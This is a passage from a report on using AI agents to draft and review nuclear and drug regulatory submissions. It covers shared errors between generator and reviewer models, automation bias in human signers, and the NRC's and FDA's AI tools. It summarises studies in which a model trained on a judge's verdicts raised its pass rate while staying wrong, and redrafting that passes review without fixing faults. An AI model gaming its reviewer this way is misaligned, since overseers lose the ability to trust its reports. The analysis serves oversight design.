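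A failed search is also weak evidence against a value. When Ahuja and colleagues let the verifier block anything it could not reproduce, 53% of the values removed this way were correct. Sending such values to a person is probably better than deleting them.

### Wrong and outdated source documents

Engineers revise designs, and old versions stay in circulation. If engineers lower the containment leak limit but the library keeps the earlier document, both agents will cite a genuine page for a number that no longer applies. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) reports a similar error in a research paper, where an AI writer copied a value from an old note even though the data contradicted it.

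*Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)* describes software from Fox's company, Nuclearn, that helps decide whether a change to a nuclear plant needs the NRC's prior approval. Fox lists document version control among the things the AI needs. Conventional software can do much of this by comparing each cited revision number with the official register.

A current document can still be wrong, so the reviewer has to check the design description against the calculation or test report behind it. Nguyen and Bagci built this into their checker, which recomputes numbers from raw data and does not accept written notes as evidence. For a converted DOE analysis, the reviewer also needs the commercial plant's own design records.

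### Instructions that both agents follow

Suppose one of Gordian's expert-written modules mistakenly assigns the fuel's safety limit to the field for its operating range. The generator, following the module, puts the limit there, and a reviewer following the same module confirms the placement. DOE does not appear to have published the instructions its reviewing agent will receive.

Fox gives an example of how a bad instruction might arise. When asked to screen a plant change, Claude Opus 4.1 produced four screening questions, but he says the industry guidance has only two. If someone copied that list into a shared template, the generator would answer four questions and the reviewer would check for four answers. Nuclearn's own system has an agent for "independent verification" that checks the analysis for oversights, but it runs on the same platform as the agents it checks.

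Some evidence suggests that seeing the writer's instructions can make a reviewer worse. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. A reviewer given only the finished work scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct. A reviewer that also received the writer's prompt scored 23.8%. The paper's first version presented this as a clear advantage for the reviewer without the prompt, but a corrected analysis found that chance could explain the difference (p = 0.057).

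The reviewer needs some of the instructions, because they contain requirements it has to check. The writing assistant in *CoWriter* (2026) shows its reviewer the document and the writing goal but not the chat history, and lets it search the sources. Ahuja and colleagues give every agent notes on what each item means, but the agent that settles disagreements does its own extraction without the notes on where and how to find values.

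This stops a bad search procedure from spreading, but a wrong definition would still mislead every agent. Better definitions raised the accuracy of both extraction agents by about one percentage point, which suggests that poor ones had caused errors in both. For a submission, a second expert could write the reviewer's instructions directly from the regulation, without seeing the first expert's version.

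### Drafts and explanations that steer the reviewer

A reviewer that sees an answer before working out its own may be biased towards it, an effect known as anchoring. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this with small models on school mathematics, using wrong answers from a model trained to produce answers the judge would accept. When told to recompute each answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the submitted answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%.

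Zhou explains the difference with a simple bound. If a reviewer reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can pass a wrong draft only by making the same mistake. So:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − reviewer's own accuracy on those items

This judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so the rate should have been at most about 7% if its calculation were fresh. The rate was 71.9%, which means that the draft was influencing the calculation.

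Answering first did not stop the models in VeriMap from misreading medical images the same way twice. The bound also explains this, since those models got most questions wrong and so had a high ceiling. In Zhou's tests on computer code, answering first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse. The method therefore suits cases where the reviewer can do the task and the statement has a definite answer, such as a leak rate. It is harder to apply to a claim that a safety margin is adequate.

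Explanations can also influence a reviewer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to 500 factual questions, with and without the writer's reasoning. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. The table converts their figures from shares of all answers into separate shares of the wrong answers and the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
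|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning persuaded the weak judge but made two of the stronger ones more suspicious, and those two also rejected many more right answers. These answers came from a small model, and when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning instead, every judge accepted more answers. A company would presumably use a strong generator, so the DeepSeek-V3.1 result may be more relevant. The judges gave immediate verdicts, and reviewers that reason for longer might do better.

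The writer's explanation can also cause false alarms. In Nguyen and Bagci's study, the writer attached a short program, or recipe, to each number to show where it came from. One auditor that could read the recipes reported 40 errors. A second audit, done without the recipes, disagreed with 17 of them. About ten of those disagreements arose because the first auditor had followed a recipe for a slightly different quantity.

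Farrag's results are good evidence against isolating the reviewer completely. A reviewer that received the drafting conversation found 94.8% of the places where the document left out an agreed decision, compared with 62.4% for one that saw only the document. The two were about equally good at finding defects visible in the document itself. However, the conversations were scripted and stated each decision clearly and correctly, which real ones may not.

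The findings are compatible if a record of decisions helps a reviewer more than an argument for a particular answer does. The order in which a reviewer receives information also matters. Ahuja and colleagues' adjudicating agent is shown the other agents' values only after it has extracted its own. For the fuel temperature, a reviewer could use the source documents and the definition of an operating range to record the range before seeing the draft.

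### Redrafting until the reviewer agrees

A company might try to make up for an imperfect reviewer by having the generator write a new draft after each rejection. Suppose every draft of a statement is independent of the last and the reviewer gives no feedback. Let a be the share of drafts that are correct, t the share of correct drafts the reviewer accepts, and f the share of incorrect drafts it accepts.

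In each round, the reviewer accepts a right draft with probability a·t and a wrong one with probability (1−a)·f. It rejects the draft with probability r = 1 − a·t − (1−a)·f, and the process starts again. The chance that the statement is right when it finally passes is:

a·t × (1 + r + r² + …) = a·t ÷ (1−r) = a·t ÷ (a·t + (1−a)·f)

The last expression is the reviewer's precision, the share of accepted statements that are correct. Lu and colleagues use the same limit in their measure of verifier gain.

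Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 95% of right drafts and half of wrong ones. Of 100 statements, the reviewer accepts 76 that are right and 10 that are wrong, so about 88% of the accepted statements are right. The reviewer sends back the other 14, and their new drafts pass in the same proportions, as do the drafts in every later round. More rounds leave fewer statements waiting for approval, but about 12% of the accepted ones are still wrong.

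If the reviewer accepts only a fifth of the wrong drafts, it passes 76 right statements and 4 wrong ones, and the limit rises to 95%. If the first reviewer accepted every right draft, its limit would rise only from 88.4% to 88.9%. To reach 99% with this generator, a reviewer that accepts 95% of right drafts could accept at most about 4% of wrong ones.

Even these limits are optimistic, because a generator tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose it always gets the same 80 statements right and the same 20 wrong. The first reviewer still accepts 76 right statements and 10 wrong ones in the first round. But each wrong statement is reviewed again after every rejection, so all 20 eventually pass. Accuracy ends at 80%, the same as without review, and using the second reviewer only delays this result. A statement that passes on its fifth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes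 on its first, so a company should keep the record of rejections.

In Zhou's coding experiment, something similar happened when a judge picked from a larger pool of candidate programs. As the pool grew from one program to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the real pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of chosen programs that worked hardly changed, rising from 27% to 29%.

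### Revising with feedback

Feedback can break this pattern by giving the generator information it lacked. A generator working from only an outdated document may write the wrong leak rate in every draft. If the reviewer has the current document and reports that the limit is 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, the next draft can be right.

In the earlier example, the first reviewer flags 10 wrong statements and 4 right ones. The effect of a round of revision is:

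change in right statements = flagged errors corrected − flagged right statements spoiled

If the generator corrects six errors and makes one right statement wrong, the number of right statements rises from 80 to 85. If it corrects one error and makes two right statements wrong, the number falls to 79. Perfect revision would raise the number to 90, since the reviewer accepted the other ten errors. With the reviewer that accepts only a fifth of wrong statements, perfect revision would raise it to 96.

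To test what kind of feedback works, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 research papers, up to six in each, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise the papers in response to an AI review. With no other check, about three errors per paper remained. When software recomputed the numbers after each edit and gave Claude the value from the data, none remained. Refusing edits at random, without giving a value, still left 2.7 per paper, so supplying the values probably mattered more than interrupting the edits.

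The papers in this test already had correct recipes for the numbers the researchers altered, which made the alterations easier for the software to detect. In a separate sample of numbers that AI writers had produced themselves, recomputation caught 14 of the 16 errors that people found. It missed the other two because the writer's recipe calculated a slightly different quantity.

The same study shows the risk of revising towards a score. When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. A revision process that stopped once the draft reached a target score could easily leave the errors in place.

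Vague feedback may even lead a generator to make changes that pass review without fixing the fault, such as attaching a citation to a wrong number. When Zhou trained a model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Training is a much stronger pressure than a few rounds of comments, but both favor whatever the reviewer accepts. VeriMap's correction loop, which involved no training, also left most wrong answers uncorrected and approved.

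### Damage from repeated editing

Each revision can also damage text that was already right. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 fields and asked for ten pairs of edits. The second edit in each pair was meant to undo the first, so a perfect model would have restored the original every time. For example, one pair asked the model to split a ledger by category and then merge it again.

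After 20 edits, three leading models of the time had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after 20. Early scores predicted final scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but 48% and 64% respectively after 20.

Those models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and reorganizing a whole document is harder than correcting one flagged sentence. Still, the results are a reason to limit what a revising agent may change. An AI judge measured the damage poorly, since its scores and the other general-purpose measures explained at most a quarter of the variation in the researchers' field-specific measures. Ordinary file-comparison software can list every change exactly. A company could let the agent rewrite only the flagged statements and send any other altered sentence back for review, even if the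 reviewer had passed an earlier version.

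## What a human expert adds after an AI review

Under DOE's plan, a human expert would validate each AI-written document after the reviewer agent had passed it. The expert would be most useful for catching errors that the generator and the reviewer share. Someone who has worked on a plant knows which systems it has and which hazards surround it, even if no document lists them. Idaho's analysts used this kind of knowledge to spot equipment from other reactors. The expert also has a good reason to read the document carefully, because they are answerable for it after signing it.

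People also seem to notice different things from language models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI and 3.4% for two people. Low overlap can also mean that each person notices few problems. But *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, 49.4% of surveyed committee members agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Nearly as many, 46.6%, agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch.

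### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the resulting errors as errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag. An expert makes the first kind by changing a correct leak rate because the reviewer agent objected to it, and the second by skimming past the wrong fuel temperature because the agent raised no objection.

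Several features of an AI-written submission make errors of omission more likely. Gordian's 208 pages would take about seven hours to read at two minutes a page, and tracing every number to its source would take far longer. The text is fluent, so a false sentence reads like a true one. Safety analyses are also hard to verify, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

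Each round of review also makes the remaining errors rarer. If a generator gets 20 of 400 statements wrong and the AI review leads to 16 corrections, the expert has to find the other four among the 400. About 99 of every 100 checks will confirm that the draft was right, which makes the next check feel like a waste of time.

An expert who sees a verdict of "ready" has reason to expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of such an expectation on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could check a draft by looking up lines in companies' financial statements. When 30% of the drafts were defective, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft if it was told the rate was 3% than if it was told the truth. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted defect, so the reviewer skipped most of a thorough check. People may respond differently, but an expert with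 a deadline has at least as much reason to check less.

### Experiments on people checking AI answers

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had created these wrong answers by using the same AI to write plausible falsehoods, then editing them to match the correct answers in format and detail.

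Participants judged answers with one of three aids: the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation of the answer. Those with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged about as accurately. Those with the explanations were also faster, but they accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. An agent told to look for faults should mislead people less. Even so, the result favours a review report that gives the expert the source paragraph rather than an argument that the draft is right.

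*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on questions in their own field. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer and citations from CORA, an AI system that searches medical sources, and could change their answers. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors. The published counts are enough to reconstruct what happened in all 736 decisions.

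| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA's advice raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but it made them less accurate on the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. They had the right answer in 48 of those before seeing the advice and in only 31 afterwards.

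If the physicians' first answers and CORA's had gone wrong independently, the same counts imply that both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. Both were wrong in 44, which gives an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.15. This is lower than the average correlations that Kohli and Gorbett and colleagues found between language models, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. After the physicians had seen CORA's answers, ρ rose to about 0.49. Experts' errors therefore do differ from the AI's, but reading the AI's answer can remove much of that difference.

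When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right were much more likely to abandon their answer if they thought a citation supported CORA. They kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no citation did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions. The finding still matters here because errors like Gordian's confusion of safety limits with operating ranges come with genuine citations.

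Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20%, while the most experienced radiologists' share fell from about 82% to 46%.

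Other experiments found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted pathology in which adopting a wrong AI output caused harm in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That total includes all the cases where the AI was right, so the figure does not show how often pathologists resisted its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public. The cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An expert who did the same would dismiss some of a reviewer agent's correct warnings.

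### When a second AI agrees

No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI reviewer's approval affects experts who read regulatory submissions. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people saw several AI outputs that agreed or disagreed with each other.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used a system that merges separate AI outputs into one recommendation. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 75% whether the outputs agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that the recommendation was right. People who could see that the outputs agreed still followed the recommendation more often and caught fewer of its errors, while seeing a conflict had no effect.

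In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. Wrong advice led teams to abandon a correct answer only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when two AIs agreed on the wrong answer. When one AI confirmed a team's own mistake, the team passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. An expert who misreads a paragraph the same way as the reviewer agent could be similarly hard to correct.

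*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people changed their answers more often to follow a unanimous panel of AI advisers. One dissenting adviser partly relieved the pressure to conform, but did not necessarily make people's decisions more accurate.

An AI review can make the expert less careful and still reduce the number of errors in the final document. Let f be the share of wrong statements the reviewer accepts, m the share the expert would miss without its verdict, and m′ the share the expert misses after seeing it. The review reduces the total if:

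f × m′ < m

In the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave a wrong answer in 44 when working alone and in 61 after seeing its advice. If a verdict of "ready" increased the share of errors an expert missed by the same proportion, the review would still help as long as the agent accepted fewer than 44/61, or about 72%, of the wrong statements. The small models in VeriMap accepted 71% of their own errors, so they would make almost no difference. An agent that accepted half would cut the errors left after the expert's review by about 31%, compared with 50% if the verdict had no effect on the expert. The reduction would be smaller if the errors the agent accepted were also harder for the expert to spot.

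### Flags that direct attention

AI review can also make people more attentive by pointing them to possible faults. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed 120 AI-made video advertisements in which AI judges had already flagged problems. Two people then reviewed 60 of the advertisements without the flags. One of them, who had also taken part in the first round, lost attention and marked far fewer scenes than the other. With the flags, the same person had marked 59% of scenes, close to their colleagues' 64% on the same advertisements.

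A comparison of two people is weak evidence, and a marked scene is not necessarily faulty. The reviewers also found most of the scripts' problems on their own, so the flags did not replace reading. A company could still give the expert the agent's flags, since they point to specific places to look. It could withhold the agent's overall verdict until the expert has finished, because that verdict gives the expert a reason to stop looking.

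### Errors that passed professional sign-off

An AI check can take the place of reading. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had written the first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He admitted filing the briefs without reading the enhanced versions, according to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The court fined him $10,000. The opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications and apparently learned of them from the court's order.

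Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, identifies the AI systems that checked the brief as Claude, Gemini and Grok and argues that they reinforced the errors. Mixon is a managing attorney at the court, but the court's opinion does not record what the lawyer asked these systems or how they replied. They may have approved the false quotations, or the lawyer may have ignored their warnings. In either case, nobody read the brief, and the three extra systems did not keep the false quotations out of it.

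Deloitte examined the computer system behind the Australian employment department's rules for welfare recipients. Its report for the department went through human review, but the published version cited academic works that do not exist. Deloitte (2025) told the finance department in September that staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Fortune (2025) reported that the corrected version also removed invented quotations attributed to a federal judge.

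The September letter said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with company policy and corrected some errors but not all. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless staff read the output without checking it against the sources. Neither letter mentions an AI review. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings and refunded part of the A$440,000 fee.

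The errors were introduced during what looked like clerical work, after the main analysis was complete. A company that uses AI to tidy an approved submission runs the same risk unless someone checks the changes.

In October 2026 the state of Western Australia sought a refund for another Deloitte report, an A$166,000 study of university mergers. Deloitte had used AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread, so AI did at least some of the checking. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes references to sources that do not exist and a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. Adding the two costs in a spreadsheet would have exposed the wrong total, but it is unclear whether AI produced it or whether the proofreading covered it.

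A signature also adds little if the signer has no time to read the document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

### Forming a view before seeing the verdict

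An expert can record an answer before seeing the AI's conclusion. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small pilot of the alternative, in which four people rated a research paper from a shared AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove much, but one would expect this narrower range if the critique had anchored the raters.

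An expert who answers before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered first but still abandoned 17 correct answers after CORA gave wrong advice. The first answers are most useful if they are kept, so that a third person can review the cases where the expert and the AI disagreed. In that study, the physician and CORA disagreed in at least 219 of the 736 decisions, including at least 48 of the 92 in which CORA was wrong. A third person would have had a chance to correct all 48, whereas the physicians ended with the right answer in only 31. This would have meant reviewing about 30% of the decisions a second time.

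The order of work may matter less where the AI is usually right. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial did not show that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, also found AI help valuable as a quality-control step, although some experts accepted its false detections.

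Asking people narrower questions can also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two candidate answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this imbalance.

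Reconstructing a 208-page chapter from its sources before reading it would take an expert most of the time saved by using AI. But the expert could first reconstruct just the values the safety case depends on, such as the fuel's operating range and safety limit.

### Do two people do any better?

Defenders of AI review can fairly reply that human checkers also make the same mistakes as each other, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The second check therefore removed about 29% of the errors left after a single check.

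Other results on double-checking are no stronger. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched from two checkers to one for several kinds of medicine and found no significant difference, but the hospital recorded only five errors before the change and four after. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

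Double-checks in nursing are often not independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes a range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows the expected answer, and warns that a record of a check does not show that it was done carefully. In a simulation with planted hazards, *Opioid Room of Horrors* found that participants completed a median of only one of the seven steps in a double-check. Two checkers can also each rely on the other to catch errors.

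The reply is therefore a good argument against treating a second human signature as proof of accuracy. It is a weaker defence of AI review, because an expert who receives a draft marked "ready" has also been primed by that verdict. The hospital evidence suggests that another signature after the verdict would add little unless the second expert works from the source documents without knowing what the first expert concluded.

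## When the regulator also reviews with AI

Once the company's expert has signed a submission, the regulator's staff are the last people likely to catch an error in it before approval. Staff at both the NRC and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now use language models for part of their review. If those models make the same mistakes as the company's models, the regulator will catch fewer of the errors that survived the earlier checks.

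### The NRC's tools

The NRC's main tool is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot launched in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers staff questions from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The agency's January inventory, published in the NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, lists Microsoft Copilot as the only other tool in use. ChatGPT, Gemini and USAi (a government service offering several models) were still in development or testing. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop that the inventory's four entries combined many uses, most of them pilots.

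Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes how NRC staff use SimplifAI to review applications to run an existing reactor at higher power. Such a review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency. Staff work with "companions", which are versions of SimplifAI with set instructions, selected documents and ready-made prompts. The project manager's companion summarizes the application and checks whether it addresses the required elements. Staff were testing the technical reviewers' companion on current applications. It compares an application with precedents and with questions the NRC has asked before.

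The check for required elements resembles the one DOE plans for its own reviewer agent. An application that has been through DOE's agent should pass easily, so the NRC would learn little from a second check.

Another use may matter more for safety. One prompt asks the companion to sort an application's technical sections into three bins under the agency's "graded approach" and give a reason for each choice. The term suggests that the bin determines how closely staff read a section. If so, a sorting mistake could leave an error in a section that nobody reads closely. A mistake in a summary is easier to recover from because the reviewer still has the section to read.

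According to Graham, Sall said in June 2026 that AI was cutting months off licensing reviews. It is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from AI, because the NRC was also making many other changes. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, last updated in December 2025, reports that staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in 18 months, nine months early. But it lists AI, including a pilot on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, under work in progress rather than accomplishments. It also describes new deadlines, core review teams and the reuse of earlier environmental work. No public comparison of similar applications reviewed with and without AI appears to exist.

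The NRC has a new chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, and expects to publish a revised AI strategy within months. Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, reports that Carusone in September named SimplifAI and Copilot as the agency's current tools and said it was exploring further uses in licensing and inspections. The NRC also planned to pilot AI agents in 2026. Both agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of a 29 September executive order. The new term covers the same technologies (NRC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026).

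### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched its assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. Staff use it to summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels, review trial protocols and choose sites to inspect. Elsa 4.0, which the FDA released on 6 May 2026, can also draft documents, analyse data and run custom agents. The agency began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data, so that reviewers no longer have to upload each document. The US health secretary told Congress in April that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026).

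In June 2025, RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that officials said they had taken steps to ensure Elsa would not hallucinate, or invent facts. A month later, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One of them said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable".

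Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff could choose whether to use Elsa. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported that he also conceded Elsa could hallucinate like any language model. The complaints came from a handful of people and concerned an early version. The FDA does not appear to have published an error rate for any version, so outsiders cannot tell whether Elsa 4.0 is better.

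The evidence on speed is no stronger. In the launch video, Makary said one reviewer had told him that one task now took six minutes instead of two to three days (RAPS, 2025). By 2026, a law firm was telling clients about this claim under a much broader headline, *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* (Wagner).

Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The FDA's parent department cut off access within days. One FDA employee said this would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*.

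In March, *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's main model. By late May, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) described the switch as having already happened. The FDA's announcement of Elsa 4.0 mentions Google's cloud but does not name the model.

Chew and Yang, who advise companies on such matters, warned that the FDA's developers would have to retest Elsa's retrieval and prompts, which they had tuned to Claude. They also pointed out that two different models might analyse a submission under review during the switch. Makary and the agency's chief AI officer have since left. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quoted an industry executive who said it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work. RAPS's *FDA names permanent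 CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* reports that the FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI.

### How an error could pass both sides

Suppose a draft contains 100 wrong statements, and the applicant and the regulator each have an AI reviewer that accepts 20% of wrong statements in tests. The applicant's reviewer accepts 20 of the 100. If the regulator's reviewer makes its mistakes independently, it accepts a fifth of those, or four. If it is the same model with the same instructions and documents, it could accept nearly all 20.

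For cases in between, the false-agreement formula applies to the two reviewers' mistakes on wrong statements. With ρ at 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine models on a different task, the regulator's reviewer accepts 20% + 0.39 × 80%, or about 51%, of the 20 wrong statements that reach it, so about ten errors get through. The tool would catch 80% of errors in the regulator's own tests but only about 49% of the errors that reach it from the applicant, because the applicant's reviewer has already removed many of those that are easy for both to catch.

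The calculation assumes that the regulator's tool passes or rejects statements. The NRC's companions mostly find, compare and summarize, so a shared misreading would more likely appear as a summary that repeats the draft's wrong fuel temperature. Staff would have to check the source documents to notice the error. A summary based only on the applicant's text can repeat its errors no matter which model writes it.

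Applicants may also start writing for the regulator's AI. Wagner and Hogan Lovells both advise companies to make submissions "AI-ready", with consistent terms and conclusions that trace back to the data tables. This sensible advice would help human readers too. But a company with access to the regulator's model could go further and redraft a section until the model flagged no problems. The regulator would then be using the model to review a section that had, in effect, already passed the same review.

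### Do applicants and regulators use the same models?

The public record on models is patchy, particularly for applicants.

| Tool | User | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gordian | DOE demonstration | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft drafting tool | Idaho National Laboratory | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| SimplifAI | NRC | An OpenAI model |
| Drafting of clinical study reports | Novo Nordisk | Claude (Anthropic) |
| AutoIND | Test on past Takeda applications | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) |
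| Elsa, until early 2026 | FDA | Claude (Anthropic) |
| Elsa, since then | FDA | Gemini (Google) |

No published case appears to show the same model being used to write and review a real application. In the nuclear field, the Idaho tool and SimplifAI both used OpenAI models. However, the Idaho chapter described a hypothetical reactor and followed DOE's format, and the NRC does not appear to have named SimplifAI's exact model. Microsoft took part in the Gordian demonstration and also supplies the NRC's Copilot, but this is not evidence that the two used the same model.

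The drug industry offers a closer match. Novo Nordisk has drafted clinical study reports with Claude, and Elsa ran on Claude for roughly its first nine months, but nothing public shows that an FDA reviewer used Elsa on a report that Claude had drafted. The February order removed this possible overlap for reasons unrelated to the independence of reviews. A company that drafts with Gemini could now create a new overlap without knowing it, because the FDA's announcement does not name the model Elsa now uses.

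There is better evidence that the two sides share sources. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says Atomic Canyon's models learned the industry's vocabulary from NRC records. SimplifAI bases its answers on NRC documents, and Gordian could search the agency's public database. A precedent that does not fit a new reactor could therefore mislead both sides even if their models had nothing in common.

Both sides may also come to share an interpretation of the rules. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reported that the NRC had collaborated on the Gordian demonstration, although DOE's list of collaborators doesn't include it. Early contact of this kind should prevent some misunderstandings, but if NRC staff helped decide what the tool should check, they would be less likely to notice later if it was checking the wrong thing.

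### Argonne's proposal for agents on both sides

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory want to automate much of the communication between applicant and regulator. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, proposes that AI agents act as intermediaries and settle routine questions. A common protocol would carry messages between the applicant's system and the NRC's, and each side's agents would use their own tools and documents. "Lightweight" exchanges and formal requests for additional information would follow separate paths.

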